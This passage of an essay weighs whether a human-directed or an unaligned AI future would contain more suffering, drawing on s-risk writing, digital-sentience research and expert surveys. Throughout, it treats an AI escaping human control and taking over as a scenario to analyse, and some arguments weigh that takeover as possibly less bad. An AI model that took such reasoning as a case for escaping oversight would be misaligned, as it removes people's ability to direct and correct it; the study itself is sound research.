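# Expected suffering in human-aligned and unaligned AI futures

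## What is being compared

Powerful artificial intelligence could shape what happens over millions of years. People might direct it according to human values (the aligned future), or it might escape their direction and pursue goals that nobody intended (the unaligned future). People who give priority to reducing suffering have written since the early 2010s about which future would contain more of it, and they have not agreed. They study the question partly because the answer affects whether they should support research into making AI do what people want.

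Brian Tomasik argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that a rogue AI would "not necessarily" reduce suffering in the long run, even if it killed all humans and other animals on Earth. The AI would still need machines, energy and knowledge to pursue its goals. The standard toy example is a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would build robots to mine and manufacture, create digital scientists to study physics, and send machines to other planets and stars for more material once it had used up the Earth. Some of those robots and scientists might be able to suffer, and there could be vastly more of them than all the sentient beings that have lived so far.

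### Takeover and extinction

A pandemic that killed everyone would not leave behind an AI that could colonize space. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, distinguishes catastrophes by their effect on technology. Biological or nuclear catastrophes would set technological progress back, perhaps permanently. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would push technology to its limits. The likely result is space colonization, meaning expansion beyond Earth that turns matter and energy elsewhere to some agent's purposes. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argues that an AI able to wipe out humanity would probably also be able to colonize space, because he finds it hard to see how an AI without general intelligence could wipe out humanity.

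In a comment on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point. He wrote that in essentially all worlds where AI disempowers humanity, "AI still takes to the stars". He thinks AI safety is about who guides the future, since there will be a long future either way. He also puts the chance that the human species would survive a takeover at perhaps 80% or more, which other commenters doubted. This dispute may matter little for the total amount of suffering, because eight billion people are a tiny share of the minds that an expanding civilization could contain.

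Even the pandemic may only postpone things. Gloor's rough guess is that large biological or nuclear catastrophes would merely delay space colonization in 80 to 93% of cases, because survivors would probably rebuild. MacAskill adds that if humans did die out, technologically capable life would probably evolve again while the Earth remained habitable. He puts the chance that some event before 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars below 1%. (Alien civilizations might also use whatever humans leave behind.)

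An assessment of AI takeover should therefore compare a human-directed future with one directed by an unaligned AI, not with an empty universe. Tomasik estimated about a 70% chance that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. That estimate compares human colonization with no colonization and doesn't address whether an unaligned AI would cause more suffering, so a reader could accept it and still prefer human direction to AI takeover on grounds of suffering alone.

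### Aligned with what

An aligned AI is one that reliably pursues what the people directing it want, whether or not that is good. An unaligned AI is one that gains control of the future and pursues goals its makers did not intend. In a human-directed future, aligned AI uses resources according to human values.

The proviso about goodness matters because people use the word "aligned" for at least three targets. An AI may follow its operator's instructions, such as to write a program or cut a cost. Most practical alignment work aims at something like this, since companies will pay for it and can check the results. An AI may instead serve current human values, which is harder because people disagree and often want conflicting things. Or it may serve idealized values, those people would hold if they knew more and had thought much longer.

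Suppose an AI runs a poultry company. If it follows its operator, it makes chicken cheaper, even if that requires crowding the birds more tightly. If it serves present human values, it has to satisfy a public that dislikes cruelty to animals but keeps buying products that involve it. If it serves idealized values, it might close the sheds altogether, provided people would want this on reflection, but nobody knows whether they would.

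Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, build this distinction into their classification of AI-driven suffering. They list uncontrolled misaligned AI separately from uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. The second category includes larger factory farms, the spread of wild-animal suffering and the creation of digital minds that suffer. They write that aligning AI with present values and practices "would not amount to genuine moral alignment" and could make today's moral blind spots permanent. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, judges that aligning AI with human intent is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent astronomical suffering from AI. Both claims fit the definitions above. Alignment is not sufficient because the people in charge may want something cruel or not care about a cruel side effect, and it is not necessary because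 an AI might happen to have unintended goals that require very few minds.

"Human-directed" futures include both a civilization that follows its idealized values and one that follows a dictator's instructions. Any estimate of the suffering in these futures has to average over both, and two people can disagree about the average simply because they expect different humans to be in charge.

### Suffering and overall value

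The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defines suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means relative to expected future suffering, and they count only suffering that present actions could affect. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines s-risks as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Both definitions refer to far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far.

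Althaus and Gloor, in their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. The unhappy beings outnumber the people now alive by more than a million billion to one, but there are ten billion happy beings for each of them. At that ratio, today's human population would contain, on average, less than one unhappy person. Althaus and Gloor classify the event as an s-risk but not as an existential risk, because an existential risk would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently ruin its potential, and this future still realizes nearly all of its potential.

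Whether such a future is worth having depends on one's normative exchange rate, which is how much happiness it takes, by one's own values, to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. If the happy and unhappy lives are equally intense, anyone whose exchange rate is below ten billion to one will prefer this future to an empty universe. Someone who thinks that no quantity of happiness makes up for severe suffering will prefer the empty universe, even if the two agree on how much suffering the future contains.

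In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that a misaligned AI would colonize space and perhaps create many digital minds as tools, without caring about their welfare. They conclude that colonization inspired by human values is better on nearly all moral views. Even if they are right, the human-directed future could contain more suffering, provided it also contains much more happiness. They add that their conclusion gives people who are pessimistic about the future an extra reason to work on alignment. For a pessimist who cares mainly about suffering, that holds only if the human-directed future contains less of it.

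Such a pessimist holds a suffering-focused view, which is any moral view that gives reducing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. Some of the views DiGiovanni describes give suffering extra weight, so an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also secures a much greater amount of good. Negative utilitarianism, in the form he describes, gives intense suffering lexical priority, which means that an act that avoids a net increase in such suffering is always better than one that does not, however much happiness the other act would bring.

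DiGiovanni also discusses a principle called the Asymmetry, which holds that it is bad to create someone whose life contains more suffering than happiness, and at best neutral to create someone whose life is good. A person can accept this and still think that making existing people happier matters as much as relieving their pain. With space, however, almost no one affected by colonization exists yet, so the principle leads to much the same priorities as the views that weight suffering more heavily.

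How people rank possible futures depends on how strongly they prioritize reducing suffering. Gloor considers a "flawed paradise" in which 99% of an astronomically large population live very well and 1% live in constant misery. People who put most weight on creating good lives would rank it close to a perfect paradise. People with weakly suffering-focused views would rank it about level with the present state of the world continuing on Earth alone, and those with strongly suffering-focused views would rank it clearly worse than that.

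Counting suffering also requires moral judgements about which minds to include and how many mild discomforts, if any, add up to one agony. Two people who agree on all the facts could rank the same two futures in opposite orders if one counts only unbearable pain and the other counts every frustration.

### Whether digital minds could suffer

Much of the suffering at issue would occur in digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may be able to feel. Tomasik argues for taking them seriously, starting with the robots that a superintelligence would need for jobs it could not script in advance. If those robots navigate, avoid damage and respond to setbacks using algorithms somewhat like those of animals, they would plausibly feel something like stress or fear. Switching off their pain might not prevent all suffering, because a robot that cared about its task could still find failure distressing.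 The same worry applies to suffering subroutines, which are processes inside a larger AI system that may themselves suffer, and to sentient simulations, which are so detailed that the beings in them have experiences.

It is uncertain whether digital minds can suffer. DiGiovanni notes that they could according to some theories of consciousness, but that this position is controversial. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argued in 2016 that a superintelligence might do better without consciousness. In humans, consciousness accompanies new tasks that demand attention, and an experienced driver on a familiar road hardly needs it, so a machine that had mastered everything might never need it. Tomasik has some sympathy with this argument and thinks that once the paperclip factories are running, most of the work might be mechanical, except for science, planning and defence. Gloor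 replies to such doubts that even a credence of 5% or lower that simulated minds can suffer leaves a great deal of expected suffering when the possible number of minds is astronomical. Beckers, in *AAAI*, likewise argues that the mere possibility of humanity causing extreme suffering to an AI deserves serious consideration, however unlikely it is. This reasoning is a good argument against ignoring digital minds, but it does not favour either future. Doubt about digital minds lowers the expected suffering in both, and it affects the comparison only if the minds in one future are more likely to be conscious than the minds in the other.

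### Why rare outcomes can decide the answer

Nobody knows how much suffering either future would contain, so the comparison has to use expected suffering. This is the average suffering across all possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each. An unlikely outcome can largely determine this average if it contains far more suffering than the others.

Here is an invented example. Future A is certain to contain 1,000 units of suffering. Future B contains only 10 units in 99 cases out of 100, and 1,000,000 units in the remaining case. The expected suffering in B is

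0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,009.9 units,

about ten times the figure for A. B would almost certainly turn out a hundred times better than A, and in expectation it is still far worse. Now lower the chance of the extreme case from 1% to 0.05%. Expected suffering in B drops to about 510 units and B becomes the better choice. The two futures tie when the chance is just under one in a thousand. For an event without precedent, it is very hard to tell a probability of 1% from one of 0.05%, and in this example everything turns on the difference.

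Gloor uses a similar example to explain where suffering-focused altruists should put their effort. Suppose that in 10% of futures life stays on Earth and carries on as it does now, factory farms included, and that in another 10% space colonization goes wrong and produces astronomical numbers of suffering minds. Turning all the earthbound futures into paradises would prevent less suffering than cutting the chance of the astronomical disaster from 10% to 9%. The same reasoning applies when comparing human direction with AI takeover. If the worst few percent of cases contain most of the suffering, a sound argument about what a typical unaligned AI or a typical human civilization would do may not settle which has more expected suffering.

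### Four answers

Some think the unaligned future would be worse, because an AI indifferent to suffering would accept any amount of it for the slightest gain, while humans would give up something to avoid it. Others think the human-directed future would be worse, because people want a universe full of conscious life, and more minds means more that could end up in misery. A third view is that the greatest danger is a near miss, an AI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that causes great harm. Still others think nobody can yet determine which future contains more suffering. Tomasik put made-up numbers on both and conceded that his analysis had "huge error bars". Some of these views are compatible. Someone who considers a near miss the greatest danger may still take either side on whether a human-directed future would be worse than one run by a thoroughly alien AI.

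## The case that an unaligned AI would cause more suffering

People who expect more suffering from an unaligned AI usually argue from its indifference to suffering. Suppose such an AI needs ten billion mining robots and can choose between a design that learns quickly because damage hurts it and one that feels nothing but takes slightly more resources to run. If the AI's goals give suffering no weight, it will build the first design, however small the saving. In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor likewise expect AI systems without explicit concern for suffering to create suffering minds "for even the slightest benefit to their objectives".

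Human owners might pay extra for the painless robots. An owner picks the painful design when it saves more per robot than the owner would pay to spare that robot the pain. The indifferent AI would pay nothing, while people with some compassion would pay something. For any given job, then, the AI would use pain wherever people would, and also where people would have paid to avoid it. This may not hold for total suffering, since people might want far more minds than the AI does. It also assumes that people notice the pain, because owners who think robots cannot feel would pay nothing either. If the painless design is cheaper, indifference does no harm, so much of the dispute concerns whether pain is useful.

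Human compassion has causes that an AI would probably lack. Tomasik points to parenting, which rewarded ancestors who responded to their children's distress. Sotala and Gloor, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, add that a superintelligence in sole control of the world would have no strategic reason to empathize with anyone. Humans live among others who can return a favour or take revenge, so concern for others often benefits them. The AI's workers could not bargain with it, since it would design what they want. It might understand their pain well enough to predict what they will do, but that understanding would not give it a reason to stop the pain unless doing so served its goals. An AI trained on human writing might pick up some human concern, but the argument assumes that it does not. An AI without human social instincts would probably also lack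 spite and sadism, so most of the suffering it caused would be a by-product of pursuing other goals.

### Workers and subroutines

An AI that spreads to other stars cannot direct every machine from the centre, because signals take years to arrive. It would have to delegate work to agents that can learn. Sotala and Gloor suggest that these agents might feel pain. Pain guides behaviour in animals, and because it evolved, it may be the simplest way to do so. If it were also the most efficient way to make worker robots or software agents do their jobs, a superintelligence would have a reason to use it.

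Tomasik cites some support for this from cognitive science. Alvarado and colleagues argued in 2002 that emotion may be central to intelligence, and that designers who give a machine cognition without emotion assume the two can be separated, which is probably not true in humans. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a robot acting in the real world would benefit from artificial emotions. Both claims are about what emotions do, such as interrupting a plan when danger appears, and not about whether a machine with the same interrupts would feel anything.

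A subroutine could suffer without having a body. Inside a large AI, one process might set targets while another tries to meet them and registers each failure. The second process might suffer even if the system as a whole did not. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a program that allocates memory across a cluster of computers. The most efficient version might be a complete agent with a model of itself. Such a program could be conscious without suffering, however, because an efficient subsystem does not obviously need anything like pleasure and pain. The AI would then contain many conscious beings that it replaced from time to time, which would trouble many people but would not add to total suffering.

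The number of suffering subroutines depends heavily on how simple a process can be and still suffer. If a basic error signal is enough, an indifferent AI would create huge numbers of them without intending to. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, they would be rarer. A low threshold would also raise the number in a human-directed future, which would run on software too. It would make an unaligned future worse by comparison only to the extent that people would look for such processes and redesign them.

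Sotala and Gloor also give a reason to expect workers with more bad feelings than good ones. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's proposal that negative emotions trigger specific responses, as fear triggers escape, while positive emotions encourage broad activities such as play, which builds skills and relationships. An AI running a command economy would need workers that respond correctly to danger, but would have little use for workers that accumulate resources of their own, so it might build in fear and leave out joy. This argument extends a hypothesis about human emotions to machines that might have no emotions. The workers would need to respond to danger, but it is less clear that they would need to feel fear to do so.

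### Whether pain is useful to a machine

The inference from evolution is weaker than it looks. Natural selection can only modify existing bodies and brains, and it could not compare pain with every alternative, whereas a superintelligence could. One alternative, which Sotala and Gloor cite from the philosopher David Pearce, is a mind that runs on "gradients of bliss". It would feel less happy after a setback but never miserable.

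Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, provides a fairly concrete example of this idea. Suppose a robot receives 0 for steering round a rock and −10 for hitting it. Adding 20 to both rewards makes them 20 and 10. In a task of fixed length, the best course of action stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the rewards. If negative rewards cause suffering, an AI could remove it without making the robot perform worse. But if a mind suffers whenever things go worse than it expected, the change makes no difference, since hitting the rock is still 10 worse than avoiding it.

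Bostrom raised a related worry that among uploaded human minds working without pause, anxious ones might be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, though Sotala and Gloor reply that his forecast depends on productivity and well-being happening to coincide.

Several research groups have recently built agents with something like pain, and their results bear on whether it would be worth having. Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, simulated a human body over several decades of wear. An evolutionary search designed internal sensors that predicted harm, and a learning agent then used the sensors to choose its actions. Its reward at each step was

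task reward − λ₁ × predicted harm − λ₂ × new damage − λ₃ × remembered harm,

where each λ sets the weight of a penalty. The agents adapted as the simulated body aged, with a 23% reduction in high-risk actions, and tests that removed parts of the system indicated that the harm signal was essential. This is decent evidence that an internal damage signal helps an agent in a fragile body. It is weaker evidence that an optimizer would arrive at pain unprompted, because the researchers supplied the sensors and the search only tuned them.

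Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, looks at when such a signal is worth having. (Nociception is the detection of damage, which can happen without any feeling of pain.) The agent receives one body and cannot safely find out how fast it wears, because every test wears it further. Each period it divides its time among activities by solving

maximize a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … subject to a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … ≤ τ.

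Here, *a* is the share of time an activity gets, *y* is what it yields, *c* is the damage signal the agent remembers from it, and *τ* is a ceiling on the total. Maass tested this on 2,000 simulated floor layers' knees. The signal and the memory together extended working life to age 59.6, compared with 55.2 for the same knees working at full effort. About 69% of the bodies gained years and none lost any. An agent that felt the damage but forgot it after each day gained only one year.

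The benefit nearly vanished for agents that had trained on a whole population of bodies. They gained 0.65 years from the same signal and produced slightly less, because training had already taught them which work to avoid. Maass concludes that the signal is worthwhile only where a threat is unpredictable for the individual, easy to avoid and very harmful if ignored. A simulated care robot met these conditions, and the signal raised its service life from 51 months to 323. A rover did not meet them, and the signal helped it little more than simple caution did. An AI with billions of similar robots could pool what they had learned, so it might have little use for pain-like signals in familiar environments. The signals would be more useful to the first machines on an unexplored planet.

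Maass also states that nothing affective is implemented in the agent. The damage signal is a number in a constraint. If that number is enough to get the benefit and nobody feels it, an unaligned AI can get the benefit without any suffering, and the saving s in the mining example falls to zero. Some philosophers would answer that pain is whatever plays this role in an agent, in which case there may already have been a little pain in Maass's simulated knees. The experiments cannot decide between these views, but they show that the functional argument depends on either the second view or another reason why feeling would make a damage signal work better.

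Other recent work leaves the same gap. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) describes an agent that learned from context whether a pain reading was good or bad. Two doses of medicine changed the reading by the same amount, but the agent learned to treat one as a reward and the other as a punishment, depending on a visual pattern. It even gave an anaesthetic a negative value although it lowered pain. So an agent can treat a pain reading as plain information. But this agent still learned to treat some outcomes as punishments, and those are where one would look for suffering.

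*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) is more worrying if one accepts its mathematical definition of how good or bad a state feels. In one experiment, a simulated body learned how strongly an injury should suppress its activity. Learning to sustain the body made it more sensitive to injury, so by the paper's definition the learning felt bad. By the same definition, it felt strongly good to learn to pursue a wirehead's objective, which rewards an agent for its own internal signal whatever happens to the body. The experiment shows that workers built to look after themselves would become more sensitive to damage, but the conclusion that they would be likely to suffer depends on the definition.

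### Mechanical factories and Schneider's objection

Even if pain helps machines that explore, most of an AI's machines might not explore. The mechanical factories that Tomasik describes would have few accidents and no hunger, predators or quarrels, which cause much of the suffering among animals. With nanotechnology, the AI might need only a few very simple manufacturing steps rather than recognizable factories. A paperclip maximizer could therefore fill a galaxy with processes that are barely sentient, if at all. Tomasik makes an exception for AIs that value something computationally complex, since they would have to keep computing after construction ended.

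He expects the remaining science, planning and defence to take at least a few planets' worth of computing power. That is a tiny share of a galaxy's computing power, but it could still involve a great deal of suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If an AI ran that many minds on one star and one in a billion suffered, 10^16 minds would be suffering, over a million times the number of people now alive. So mechanical factories would make the unaligned future much less bad than a galaxy of frightened miners, but we can't conclude from this that it would contain little suffering in absolute terms.

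Susan Schneider's efficiency argument, that a superintelligence might do better without consciousness, would also apply to the digital scientists. In her 2016 *Nautilus* essay, *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien*, she adds that silicon might not support consciousness, or might do so only in special circumstances. The properties that make a system good at processing information may differ from those that make it conscious. In that case, conscious machines would exist only if someone deliberately engineered them.

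People might want conscious machines for company or as descendants, whereas an unaligned AI would have no obvious motive to build them. But Schneider also describes a reason for people to avoid them. A company that found it had built sentient robots could face accusations of slavery or a ban on its products, so it might look for designs that feel nothing. An unaligned AI would not have this reason to check whether its machines were sentient. This argument lowers the estimate of suffering in the human-aligned future, while her efficiency argument lowers it for the unaligned one.

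Eric Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?*, gives two replies to the efficiency argument. One is that new problems never run out, because mathematics contains problems of unlimited difficulty and an AI with rivals would always benefit from being slightly cleverer than they are. A reader objected that a superintelligence would prevent rivals from arising, at least anywhere it could reach. Schwitzgebel doubted that it could do this over large distances, since far-apart regions cannot coordinate and might split into competing AIs.

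The other reply appeals to theories on which a state is conscious when its content is available throughout a system. A large AI would need to share information widely among its parts to coordinate them, and on these theories the shared information would be conscious. Another reader, who worked on AI architectures, saw no reason why routines for sharing information should produce experience when other routines did not. Schwitzgebel granted that sharing information was not sufficient for consciousness in every system.

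The case for suffering requires an AI to be conscious and to have states that feel bad. Schwitzgebel's replies make a conscious superintelligence more plausible, but he argues only for consciousness. His example of a conscious state is the perception of a lot of light from one direction, and an AI could perceive light without minding it.

### Simulations and experiments

An AI might also create minds in order to study them. Bostrom called the resulting harm "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's summary of that part of the book, *Superintelligence 12* (2014), defines it as an AI containing morally relevant computations and treating them badly. In the main example, an AI simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. If the simulations are detailed enough to be conscious, the AI has created people, put them through whatever it wanted to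 study, and killed them.

Sotala and Gloor extend the idea to whole biospheres. An AI might rerun the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often life produces intelligent civilizations, and so whether it should expect to meet any. A faithful rerun would repeat the starvation, disease and predation of hundreds of millions of years. An AI could also simulate alien societies to work out how they would behave. (A further motive, which Bostrom mentions too, is to threaten someone who cares about the simulated minds.)

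Tomasik gives more weight to experiments on minds than to suffering among workers. An AI that wanted better digital scientists might test large numbers of mind designs, including ones that malfunctioned badly, and it would have no reason to provide the digital equivalent of anaesthesia. Human scientists do many painful experiments on animals, but public opinion and their own sympathy push them to reduce the pain. Arbital describes how an AI deciding how to modify itself might run and delete huge numbers of models of its possible future selves, some of them conscious. Population size would not limit the number of models, since an AI could consider many possible versions of each person or civilization.

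An AI might not need simulations this detailed. Tomasik points out that simulating a planet exactly seems to require a computer at least as large as the planet. An AI with a billion planets could then simulate at most about a billion worlds, which is an extremely inefficient way to do science. It would do better to leave out most of the detail. A simple model of foxes and rabbits, for instance, tracks only the size of each population and has a rule for updating each one. It can predict booms and crashes without containing any animal that could feel hunger.

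An AI could use coarse models like this to answer many of its questions about life elsewhere. If climate, geography and resources largely determine how a planet develops, the AI can model those and ignore individual creatures. Even if small accidents strongly affect each planet, it could run many rough simulations to estimate how often civilizations appear. It might also run physical experiments, such as recreating a planet's early chemistry in a laboratory to see whether life emerges.

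Tomasik still expects detailed simulations because of computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's principle that one can learn what some systems do only by running them step by step. If brains and ecosystems are like this, simple models will give wrong answers. But the principle doesn't determine how much detail a particular question requires. Even the fox and rabbit model may have to be run step by step, and running it doesn't create any simulated foxes.

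Behaviour is harder to predict without simulating something like a mind. Arbital compares this to modelling an aeroplane. A rough model needs only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but an engineer's model has to include the flow of air over the wings, and better predictions require computation that looks more like a detailed simulation of flight. Similarly, the best model of how a person or an alien negotiator would respond to an offer may have to reproduce much of their thinking, and a simulation can contain a mind without including individual atoms or neurons. An efficient AI could avoid simulating any specific person by working with probabilities over many possible people at once, but Arbital warns that even this might involve enough person-like computation to create someone.

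Knowledge is also easy to copy, so an AI might need to run each painful experiment only once, whereas it would need miners on every planet. But Grace's summary describes an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips, and which keeps using resources forever to become more certain that there are ten. Such an AI could keep finding reasons to run another simulation. A paperclip maximizer would stop running simulations sooner, once the same resources would produce more paperclips in a factory than in a laboratory.

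### How large a target suffering is

Althaus and Gloor think the case for expecting astronomical suffering does not depend on any one of these mechanisms. In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, they call it a disjunctive prediction, meaning that it comes true if at least one of many possible routes occurs. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. People tend to underestimate probabilities of this kind.

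However, the routes are not independent, because every route involving digital minds requires that digital minds can suffer. If there is a 30% chance that they can, and the ten routes are independent given that they can, the total probability falls to about 20%. That is still high for an outcome this bad. But the argument shows only that an unaligned future could easily contain a great deal of suffering, and a human-directed future also has many routes to it.

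Althaus and Gloor also compare how many arrangements of matter would be good or bad. Human values are complicated, so few possible arrangements contain anything people would value highly on reflection. They argue that more arrangements contain strong suffering, so suffering is more likely to arise by accident. They give the example of a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance out of random particles. Many people would care little about one that felt intense happiness for a few seconds, with no life or relationships around it, but would be concerned about one in agony. They admit that an indifferent AI might also create happy subroutines by accident.

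Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that very few of the possible arrangements of matter are minds that suffer. An AI that optimized for something random, such as paperclips or an all-white field of view, would therefore almost certainly create neither suffering nor pleasure, unless the AI itself could feel.

Both claims about arrangements could be true. Suppose that out of every trillion arrangements, one is something people would value highly and a hundred contain severe suffering. Severe suffering is then a hundred times more likely than value to arise by accident, but an arrangement picked at random will still almost never contain it. Althaus and Gloor's count depends on a demanding standard for value and a low one for disvalue, as their Boltzmann brain example illustrates. The count helps to show that accidental good would not make up for accidental harm. But the number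 of good arrangements doesn't affect the amount of suffering, so Byrnes's comparison with arrangements that contain no minds is more useful for estimating that amount.

Byrnes's argument works best for an AI's final products, such as paperclips, which nobody expects to suffer. A machine that has to find iron on an unfamiliar moon is more likely to suffer. The AI would choose that machine's design for usefulness, so the share of random arrangements that suffer is little evidence of whether the machine would. Althaus and Gloor point to natural selection, which was not directed at causing or preventing suffering but produced vast amounts of it in wild animals because animals that suffered left more descendants. That is a precedent for indifferent optimization leading to suffering, but it is a single case, and natural selection could not have built an unconscious machine to do the same job.

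## The case that a human-directed future would contain more suffering

A paperclip maximizer would create minds only where they helped it make paperclips. People want minds for many other reasons, such as having children, friends, pets and opponents in games, and some hope that life will fill the galaxy. An aligned AI would help people get what they want. It might treat the average mind far better than an unaligned AI would, but the future it built could still contain more suffering because it contained many more minds.

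Here is the argument with invented numbers. An unaligned AI runs 10^20 minds for science and planning, and half of them are miserable. People direct their own AI to create 10^30 minds and look after them so well that only one in a million is miserable. The unaligned future contains 5 × 10^19 miserable minds and the human-directed future contains 10^24, which is 20,000 times as many. For the human-directed future to contain fewer, people would have to keep the miserable share below one in twenty billion.

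Tomasik thinks that most humans who discovered a vast new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary hostile to such ambitions, describes utilitarians at AI companies who already imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs. A utilitarian who wants to maximize pleasure minus suffering would avoid pointless misery, but would accept creating a miserable mind if doing so allowed enough happy ones to exist.

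Birth rates have fallen in nearly every country that has grown rich, which suggests that people's desire to create new people is limited. But a few people who wanted many more minds might be enough, since one person with a galaxy's worth of computers could create more minds than have ever lived, whatever everyone else preferred. An unaligned AI might also need a great many minds for its work, in which case a human-directed future would no longer contain more minds than an unaligned one.

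### Animal farming as a precedent

People kill roughly 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens. Hardly anyone involved wants the birds to suffer, but crowding them saves money. Many digital minds could end up in the same position, working for owners who would have to pay extra to treat them well.

Technology made farming harsher for animals. Vitamin D in feed allowed farmers to keep chickens indoors all year, and antibiotics helped them control disease in crowded flocks. Disease had previously limited how closely farmers could pack the birds, which gave the chickens some protection that human sympathy did not. An aligned AI would be very good at removing practical limits like this one.

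Digital minds may get even less sympathy than chickens. Most people who see a chicken struggle and cry out recognize that it is in pain, but a program that runs an asteroid mine has no face or voice. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, suggests that people might attribute sentience to AIs that talk to them but not to equally advanced systems that work in the background. Companies could also design AIs that hide their own desires.

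The analogy with factory farming is weaker when it comes to need. Farmers raise chickens because, until recently, nobody could make chicken meat any other way. A civilization that can reach the stars would hardly need birds to turn grain into protein, and even some pessimists about human values expect factory farms for biological animals to die out for this reason. They worry about more efficient systems that people run with the same attitude. Factory farming is a good guide to those systems only if useful digital work can't be done without pain, as meat once couldn't be made without an animal.

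Current AI policy gives animals little weight. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, Stewart reports that he and Ronen Bar analyzed intergovernmental AI frameworks and found that these systematically exclude animals' interests. The few that mention animals usually treat them as a resource for people or as part of an ecosystem. This is some evidence of what officials think AI is for, but it is weak evidence about the distant future, because the drafters were mostly thinking about risks to people and omitting animals now doesn't bind anyone to exclude them later.

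### Digital workers and companions

Caviola warns that if people wrongly conclude that their AIs feel nothing, they might keep billions or trillions of sentient workers in conditions like slavery, and might run distressing simulations for purposes as trivial as marketing. Developers and customers would also have a motive to make this mistake, because recognizing sentience could be expensive for both.

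Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates how many candidates for such treatment there may be by 2050. Shiller, who works at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counts AI systems with enough of certain observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. The main method goes through possible uses one at a time, from virtual friends to military drones, and estimates how many customers would adopt each. Adding the uses together gives these totals:

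| Year | Median | Mean | High estimate (97.5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

Some unlikely scenarios with enormous populations raise the means far above the medians. In the median case, most digital minds are companions, assistants and game characters, and their numbers are limited by how many people want them. But if companies used mind-like systems for research and office work, they could run as many as they found profitable. Shiller also projects the supply of AI chips and concludes that computing power would probably not be the main constraint.

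Counting minds can be misleading because some would be active for much longer than others. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend would be active for six hours a week, while a virtual researcher might live through ten subjective years in each calendar year. On those figures, one researcher has as many hours of activity as about 280 friends. However, Shiller's definition does not require consciousness, and the case for counting a system as a mind may be weakest for the systems with the greatest economic potential. A company might do its research with a collection of specialized tools that has no personality.

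### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people directly about systems that can feel. The survey ran in February and March 2025, and respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They were told to count only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, or capacity to be better or worse off.

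The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle. The median probability that someone would create one was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, and estimate how quickly the population would grow. The median estimates were five years until digital minds together had the welfare capacity of a billion humans, and ten years until they had that of a trillion.

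These forecasts probably lean towards early and rapid growth. The sample over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. The seven forecasters gave a median of 15% for digital minds by 2040, compared with about 50% among the researchers who study them. One respondent also pointed out that assuming a digital mind is built by 2040 favours rapid growth, because such minds would then presumably be easy to build. A minority expected far slower growth. Excluding those who answered "never", the mean time to reach a trillion humans' capacity was nearly 500 years.

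Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives. They predicted the net welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one is created, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral. The median answer was 5, and 20% of those who answered expected net welfare to be negative. Optimists argued that developers could design minds to be happy, that happy minds might be more productive and easier to sell, and that digital minds might be able to edit out their own bad experiences. Pessimists expected owners to treat digital minds as tools and developers to optimize them for usefulness. Some thought training might be the worst part, because it can involve strong punishment signals.

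Even if the optimistic respondents are right, there could be a great deal of suffering, as in Gloor's flawed paradise. If digital minds have the combined welfare capacity of a trillion humans and 1% of that capacity belongs to miserable minds, their misery would equal that of 10 billion miserable humans, which is more than the number of people now alive. The survey therefore supports the claim that people might soon create very large numbers of minds, but it provides little evidence about how much those minds would suffer and does not compare them with the minds an unaligned AI would create.

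### Simulations and wildlife for their own sake

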